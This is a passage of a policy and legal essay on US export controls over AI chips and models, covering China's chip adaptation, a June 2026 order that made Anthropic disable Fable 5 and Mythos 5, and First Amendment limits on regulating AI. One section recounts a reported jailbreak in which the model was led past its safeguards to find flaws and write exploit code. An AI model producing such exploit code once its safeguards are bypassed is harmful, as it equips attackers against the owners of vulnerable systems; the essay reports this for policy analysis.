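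The chip shortage has put China's data centres years behind, but it seems to have delayed its models by only months. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A developer with fewer chips can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's answers, or find ways to use less computing. The shortage may affect products more than test results, because a lab that is short of chips can serve fewer customers even if its model is nearly as good.

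### Signs that China is adapting

Chinese chips have become useful sooner for running models than for training them. Many weaker chips can share the work of running a model by serving different users, but in a large training run all the chips have to work together without failing. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported in its account of Huawei's production that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that the company still produced most of its output on Western hardware. By December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

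Chinese chips are also starting to power training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. Even if it is true, it doesn't show that the chips were as cheap or convenient as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few years, largely because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

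Controls may have helped Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Chinese labs that can't buy Nvidia chips have to spend months adapting their code to Huawei's, which they would otherwise have little reason to do. Each lab that switches helps Huawei find faults and improve its software, and some may not return to Nvidia even if the controls end. This is the main argument for selling China chips that are good but not the best.

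The opposing argument is about quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That many chips would equal about 37 Horingers. Under the January rule, though, Nvidia could sell three million to China only if it supplied six million to American customers, so actual sales would probably be much smaller.

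American companies have lost revenue. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing still rose 50% from a year earlier. The same article quotes a Huawei executive as saying that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions. The lost sales might matter more in the long run if Huawei uses its protected home market to become a competitor elsewhere.

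### What would have happened without the controls?

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without export controls, or what they would have built with those chips. American companies were already spending far more on data centres, so a gap in computing power would probably have existed anyway. China had also been subsidising its chip industry since at least 2014, and would have kept trying to replace American suppliers. Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 shows the size of the gap but not how much of it the controls caused.

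China's own policy makes it harder to tell how much export controls have slowed it down. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let them have. Part of the shortage since then may therefore result from China's policy of self-reliance, though China might have been less willing to accept a shortage if it had trusted American supplies.

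The controls were also never as strict as their supporters wanted. Chinese companies could buy H800s until late 2023, H20s for most of the next two years, and computing time abroad until November 2026, while smugglers supplied an unknown number of better chips. If Chinese models stayed within months of the frontier under those conditions, it may be because computing power matters less than supporters of controls think, or because Chinese developers got more of it than regulators intended. The record so far fits both explanations, which lead to opposite policies.

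There is little sign that the controls reduced the total amount of frontier training, which is what would matter to a government that wanted to slow dangerous AI everywhere. When Nvidia could not sell H20s in China, it sold about $650 million worth to customers elsewhere, and the factories that make its best chips have had more orders than they could fill. A chip that BIS kept out of China was likely to end up in an American data centre, where training a model on it required no export licence.

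## Can export controls restrict AI models themselves?

Chip controls can make a model harder to train, but they don't restrict one that is already running. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department tried for the first time to control finished models directly, targeting two of them. Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days and no court ruled on them, but they changed how American companies release new models.

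### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person (roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident), including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. Britain's AI Security Institute,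 which had been testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, according to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

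### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The letter followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

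Anthropic gives a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

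Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. All of them could write equivalent code. If that is right, attackers could still get from other models everything Fable had been shown to give them. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but several of the models belong to other companies, so it could not easily have hidden a contrary result from those companies.

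Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a different part of the Commerce Department, assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

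The two sides may have been worried about different things. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a complete bypass of those safeguards would have given the public one of the best hacking tools. Officials could reasonably have seen a small bypass as a sign that a larger one was coming. Anthropic accepted that someone would probably find a general jailbreak eventually, but argued that this was true of every company's models and that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases.

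Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

### The provisions behind the letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. Commerce uses these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and public rules often follow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of Lutnick's letter as unprecedented because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

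The letter cited two provisions. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. A statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Commerce has a reasonable argument under each. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could use it. One of the statute's examples of an interim control is informing a person that they need a licence, as Lutnick did.

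But the regulation covers a short list of countries, while the letter applied equally to people elsewhere, such as a programmer in Toronto. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain what military intelligence work the models would help with. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked whether Commerce had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that they believed the statute required (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

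Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an "is informed" letter. That may answer the objection under the regulation, but it doesn't address the House members' point that the statute has its own procedure.

### Weights, outputs and access

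Both provisions also depend on an export taking place. Inside the United States, that means a deemed export, in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough, and briefly seeing an item may not be either.

Suppose an Indian citizen on a work visa joins a lab in San Francisco and copies a model's weights to her own machine. She then asks the model to write a wedding toast and to design a radar part that is on the export control list, and it produces the design.

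Monday's copying probably counts as a release. Rozenshtein calls control of the weights the cleanest fit for export law, because the weights are the technology itself. A control on weights alone would not have affected Anthropic's customers, since the weights never leave the company's servers, but it would have affected foreign employees who work directly with the weights, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

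Up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom such a ban would not cover, so the paper's conclusion that it locks out most of the labs' engineers is too strong. Labs can also keep foreign staff at work under a technology control plan, as universities and defence contractors already do. These plans combine staff screening, restricted access and logs of who used what.

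Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology, because the legal definition depends on what the information is for, not on who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably fall under the State Department's separate controls on weapons technology. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

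On this reading, the developer is the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could owe a fine even if the user had obtained the answer by deception. The rules exclude published information, but this does not always protect the developer, because a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one person does not publish it.

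Developers would find export controls on a model's outputs very hard to obey. An expert can take hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the decision depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about.

Such a control would also not explain the June letter, which named the models rather than any particular outputs. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could defend a complete ban on foreign use only as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. Whether the ban was legal would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that answers nobody has asked for yet amount at most to potential access.

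The letter required a licence even for the wedding toast, which is the hardest case for Commerce to defend. The engineer sees no weights or source code, and the toast is not controlled information. Under the same BIS opinions that let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that BIS still had these opinions on its website. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which would hardly have been necessary if BIS could already control remote access. Even in its November rule on rented chips, BIS regulated the hardware and did not call the rental an export.

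Commerce's best reply is that access can transfer some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of doing this.

The essay answers with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code can be an ordinary export, though they don't receive the model's object code. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it better justifies limiting heavy use than banning a foreigner from asking a single question.

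Commerce had firmer options. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above a stated technical threshold in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, so that every developer would know which systems worried the government. That would define the controlled item but leave open whether using it remotely is an export. The Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute granting those powers exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

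### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion is a small San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to set the order aside (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR.

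Legion's founder later described the shutdown under oath in the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in another group's case. Rothrock learned of the order when Fable 5 stopped responding during work on four large projects. Customers had no procedure for asking to have their access restored. Legion had not yet launched a product that relied on Fable 5. If it had, lawyers with court deadlines would have lost it too.

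The government withdrew the letter a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case before a court ruled. Commerce could therefore send another company a similar letter on the same legal theory. If it again lifted the controls within three weeks, a court might again have no time to rule.

### Why BIS can't recall published weights

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put model weights on the export control list. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since foreign buyers could download the open-weight model instead.

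BIS had abandoned the rule, so officials had no listing for advanced models when they became worried about Fable 5. That may be one reason they used a letter instead.

Even without that exemption, the EAR generally do not apply to published software and technology. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exclusion because Fable 5 was so widely available. That seems doubtful, because people outside the company could use Fable 5 but not copy it. The exclusion fits open-weight models much better.

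Export controls are also hard to enforce once a model has been published. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive and can be downloaded over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. Once thousands of people have copies, BIS cannot find and delete them all. It would have to act before publication by forbidding a developer to post its own work, which raises free-speech questions. It also has little power over a Chinese lab that posts a model it built itself.

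Commerce could shut down Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic held the weights and ran the model on servers it controlled. A developer that keeps its weights secure is therefore easier to stop than one that publishes them. This is backwards from a safety point of view, because anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

### From voluntary review to licensing

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. It also disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

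On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

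The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing and that the review is voluntary in name only. Legally, OpenAI could have refused, because the executive order did not require it to wait and Commerce had sent it no public order. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step.

Kessler's testimony strengthens the critics' case, however. When asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate, he said BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if its developer bypasses the review. That threat can work even if the legal theory behind it is weak. A company that declined a request would risk a letter on launch day, and although it might win in court months later, its competitors would have newer models by then.

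Officials reportedly finished the framework around 1 August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* (Conner, 2026) lists some of what outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share their models with other governments.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported that the group's complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information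 on AI Testing Framework*.

On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of these records. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed exemptions for it, including the one for classified information.

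Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of how officials test for hacking skills could help people evade the tests. The case for keeping participants' names or the legal basis secret seems weaker. According to Rothrock, about a hundred organisations reportedly get early access to covered models, and Legion cannot find out whether its competitors are among them or how to apply. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving only one political party early access before an election. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

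Few of the critics oppose such a power altogether. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions that courts can review. Anthropic also supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Kessler expects more rules on releasing frontier models, but also told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

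### How competitors responded

Foreign developers quickly began to advertise that Washington could not switch off their models. The day after the letter, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which businesses can download and run on their own machines. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed a day later with an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese lab, promoted its Fugu Ultra as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

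Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The advertising clearly responded to the shutdown, but the models can't have been trained and released in response to it, because that takes longer than a day or two. They also report that Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, compared with less than 2% in late 2024. Most of that growth probably came before June. Developers who use OpenRouter are also unusually willing to switch models, so the figure is weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

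Rothrock's declaration shows more directly how a customer might react. After June, Legion had to consider moving some of its few engineers from product development to building backups, including models that run on its own machines. Legion's customers had a new reason to ask whether its service could disappear overnight, and Rothrock could not tell them. If many companies build such backups, American developers will lose some business, and more of the world's AI will run on downloaded models that export controls cannot restrict.

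## What may a government forbid, and who checks it?

When Fable 5 disappeared in June, its users had no official they could ask to restore it. The government could have met this procedural complaint by publishing its reasons and letting a judge review them. A separate complaint is that governments have no right to forbid certain things, however fair the procedure. The main limit of this kind in the United States is the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. In the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption programs as weapons, courts had to decide whether the amendment covers software.

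### The encryption dispute

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Strong encryption was then on the US list of munitions, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. Copies of PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years. They dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court decided whether Zimmermann had exported anything.

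Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. The department told him he needed a licence, at first for his academic paper as well as his source code, the text of a program as programmers write it. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, because they use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but the judges replied that expression does not lose protection because it also has a function. The ruling is narrower than the idea that "code is speech", for which people often cite it. The judges expressed no opinion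 on object code, the version that a computer runs, and did not say that the government could never restrict encryption. They struck down this licensing scheme because it gave officials unlimited discretion and applicants too few safeguards.

The ruling has no legal force today. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the rehearing never took place because the government had changed its rules.

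Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The court called for "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the government to show that a restriction serves an important interest and that the harm is real, "not merely conjectural". The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption controls passed this test, because the rules had just changed. In 2001 another appeals court applied the same test to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, and upheld an order against posting it.

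The government loosened its controls on encryption exports in two steps. In 1996 President Clinton moved oversight of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce then let companies export somewhat stronger products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail products after a single technical review, and people to post publicly available source code if they notified the government. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but American software companies also feared losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shops needed encryption.

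The Supreme Court has not ruled on when code is speech, and it may soon have to. New Jersey made it a crime to send files for 3D-printing guns to unlicensed people in the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who claims its protection must show that their particular use of the code communicates ideas. Defense Distributed, the company challenging the law, lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed.

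In April the Third Circuit refused to rehear the challenge to New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files, which it had upheld (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to resolve what they called a split among the appeals courts. The justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If they take the case, their ruling could decide how lower courts treat AI models.

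### Bomb designs and bird flu

Even if something is clearly speech, a government may argue that it is too dangerous to publish. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government could stop publication on national security grounds only if publishing would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

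In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin found that a magazine article met this standard. *The Progressive* was about to publish Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is "born secret", or classified from the moment anyone creates it, even a private person. The judge barred publication, reasoning that free speech is of no use to people killed in a nuclear war. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine published the article.

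In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat this as the closest precedent for classifying AI research. They think classification would be hard to defend because the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does, while AI had not yet shown comparable destructive power. The July 2026 incident gives the government some evidence, but the damage was limited, so a judge applying the 1971 standard would probably still allow a paper on AI agents to be published.

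A government can use export law to restrict publication. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government said that sending his paper on the work to the American journal *Science* would be an export of controlled know-how under EU rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest, received it, and published the paper in June 2012.

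Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in 2013 a Dutch court read both exemptions narrowly and ruled for the government. In 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds. It did not decide whether he had needed a licence, so European scientists who work on listed technology still have no clear answer.

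The American judge had to judge how much damage the article would do, while the Dutch court mainly had to decide whether the information was on a list and whether an exemption applied. The Dutch test is much easier for a government to meet.

### Is an AI model speech?

Research papers on AI have the strongest claim to First Amendment protection. Training code also has a good claim, because engineers write it in languages that other engineers can read and discuss it at conferences. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training code, though perhaps less strongly when a company writes it for a commercial product.

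**Training runs** are harder to classify as speech or conduct. Running chips for three months looks like conduct, and the 10^25-operation limit in the US bill applies whatever opinions a model expresses. But Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that a developer who selects training data and sets a model's guardrails is exercising editorial control. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects such control when social media companies decide which posts to show. A developer could also cite a 1983 case that struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, although the tax did not depend on what they printed. The government could reply that it limits large runs because of what the resulting models can do, such as break into computers. That reply seems strong for a general limit on computing, but weaker for a rule that applies only to models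 trained on text.

**Model weights** have caused the most disagreement. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions to a machine. Even a skilled engineer can't learn what a model does by reading billions of numbers. People can learn from weights by experimenting with them, but Rozenshtein cites the law professor Orin Kerr's reply that people can learn about anything this way. A padlock isn't speech, for example, even though handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works.

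Rozenshtein accepts two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, as a ban on a video game would. Someone might also publish weights as a protest against regulation, though the government could still restrict this if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and went no further than necessary.

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view. Paradis argues that weights are data on which other programs act, and that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech that its developer chose. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Weights are unreadable until a program decodes them, but so is a digital photograph, which the First Amendment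 protects. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at a model's size or distribution should have to pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary.

The comparison to a photograph is imperfect because decoding a photograph returns the picture someone took, while a model produces answers nobody has written. Paradis acknowledges this difference but sees no basis in existing doctrine for treating it as decisive. The Third Circuit's ruling has since made Paradis's position harder to defend, because a developer in that court's territory would have to show that sharing the weights communicates something. A researcher who shares a small model so that colleagues can study its internal workings might be able to show this, but a company that posts weights so that customers can run a chatbot would find it harder.

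**Outputs** look the most like speech, but no person writes them. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and users have no First Amendment right to receive them. Barthold replies that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which a model has no rights but a person who uses it to write or draw is still speaking. That seems the most likely result, because otherwise a government could censor any essay a student drafted with a chatbot.

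Even if the First Amendment protects AI outputs, the government could still restrict some of them. A law against giving out instructions for biological weapons restricts speech because of its content, so it would have to pass strict scrutiny, which it might well do. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that covered even teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent.

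An American government thus has the strongest legal case when it limits chips or very large training runs, a weaker one when it restricts open weights, and the weakest when it restricts research papers. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

### Germany's right to do research

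Article 5(3) of the German constitution, the Basic Law, directly protects the freedom of research. Unlike the same article's guarantee of free expression, this protection has no clause letting ordinary laws limit it. The Federal Constitutional Court defines research broadly, as a serious and systematic attempt to find the truth. The right covers the choice of question and method as well as publication. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, has never recognised a general right to carry out experiments.

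A German lab could argue that a ban on a training run violates its rights even if it never planned to publish anything. Judges would have to decide whether a run meant to produce a commercial chatbot is research or manufacturing.

Even if AI development counts as research, the state can restrict it to protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. The restriction must be proportionate, which means it must help achieve its purpose, no milder measure would work as well, and its benefit must justify the burden. In 2010 the court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms, partly because scientists had not yet settled their long-term effects. The government could make a similar argument about superintelligence. But it would have more trouble defending a ban on every model that can deceive, since testing or supervising such models might be enough.

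### Permission before publication

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, through a court order or a licensing rule. American courts distrust prior restraints more than later punishment, because they let officials suppress speech before the public can judge it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court set three conditions for a licensing scheme. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review the decision quickly. And the censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified.

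The encryption rules failed at least the first two. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but a referral had no time limit. The only deadline for an internal appeal was "a reasonable time", and no court could review the result. Officials could refuse an export if it was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy, a standard the Ninth Circuit considered hardly a limit at all.

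The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had similar weaknesses. Harvard Law Review describes it as secret and issued without warning, and its restrictions had no end date. The *Freedman* conditions apply only if model weights or access to a model count as speech. If they do, a court would probably have found the letter's procedures inadequate.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that because nobody knows whether weights are speech, any scheme that licenses them should include First Amendment protections. For example, officials could have 30 days to test a model against published criteria. To block its release, they would have to prove to a judge that it was dangerous, and the judge could examine secret evidence in private. The scheme would then probably survive whichever way the Supreme Court ruled on whether code is speech.

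Under such protections, testers may not find a dangerous ability within 30 days, and a developer could publish the weights as soon as the deadline passed. The government couldn't undo the release, so it might want a longer limit for the most powerful models, and courts might allow one. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit system that doesn't depend on the content of speech, such as one for events in a park, needs clear standards and court review but not all the *Freedman* safeguards. Mark and Scher expect that a well-designed licensing scheme for AI would survive a court challenge, partly because safety tests target dangerous behaviour more than ideas.

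### Fair warning and equal treatment

Under American law, a criminal statute is void for vagueness if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it encourages officials to enforce it unfairly. The gun-file case shows how much uncertainty courts accept. Defense Distributed objected to the words "may be used", since a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The Third Circuit upheld the law because it covered only certain digital files, and only if they could program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. A jury might find it hard to determine whether a file can do that, but this is a question of fact, and the defendant must be acquitted if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt.

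The computing limit in the US superintelligence bill easily passes this test. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is much weaker, because experts disagree about what could lead to it, not just about whether someone has proved it. If Parliament passed ControlAI's draft, British courts could interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights, but they could not strike it down.

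Vague laws also make selective enforcement easier. If every leading lab arguably breaks the law, officials can choose to prosecute the one that criticises them. American defendants rarely win by claiming selective prosecution. They must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and acted for a forbidden reason, such as the defendant's race or political speech. An AI developer would struggle to find another company in a similar position, because there are few frontier companies and their models differ.

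A licensing agency can punish critics more quietly, by delaying their applications. The Ninth Circuit cited a 1996 report in which encryption sellers said they had reason not to complain publicly because they were at the regulators' mercy. The June letter raises the same concern because it singled out one company and the government did not publish its reasons.

Civil suits carry less risk of official favouritism because officials don't choose the defendants. But under a law like Texas's SB 8, almost anyone can sue, including a rival or political opponent who does so for the wrong reasons.

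### Who can overrule the officials?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider comments, and a court can cancel decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of these duties and from this kind of court review. Congress has long treated export controls as part of foreign policy, where publishing the reasons for a decision could reveal intelligence and a delay could let the goods leave the country.

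A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. The second claim is very hard to win. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. A court might therefore agree that Commerce in June misread the word "export" but still refuse to intervene if the mistake was not extreme enough.

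| | Criminal ban | Civil liability | Published export rule | "Is informed" letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | The legislature | Judges, through precedent, or the legislature | BIS, under a broad statute | BIS, under the same statute |
| Who gives reasons? | Judges explain rulings, but juries don't explain verdicts | Judges explain rulings, but juries don't explain verdicts | BIS, in the published rule | BIS, in as much detail as it chooses |
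| Is it public? | Yes, and so is the trial | Mostly, but many settlements are secret | Yes, though often without advance comment | No, unless someone releases it |
| Who can correct a mistake? | A trial court, a jury and appeals courts | A trial court and appeals courts | BIS or Congress; courts only in narrow cases | BIS or Congress; courts only in narrow cases |

Criminal bans have the strongest checks, which suits the severity of their penalties. But a trial can take years, while a letter takes effect in a day. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that President Trump's June executive order on AI also relies on broad discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

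A government can act quickly and still have a judge review its decision. In an emergency, a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for up to 14 days, and then hold a hearing. Congress could apply the same limit to letters about AI models. Under that limit, BIS could still have shut down Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to justify the shutdown to a judge by 26 June.

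### What does the public want?

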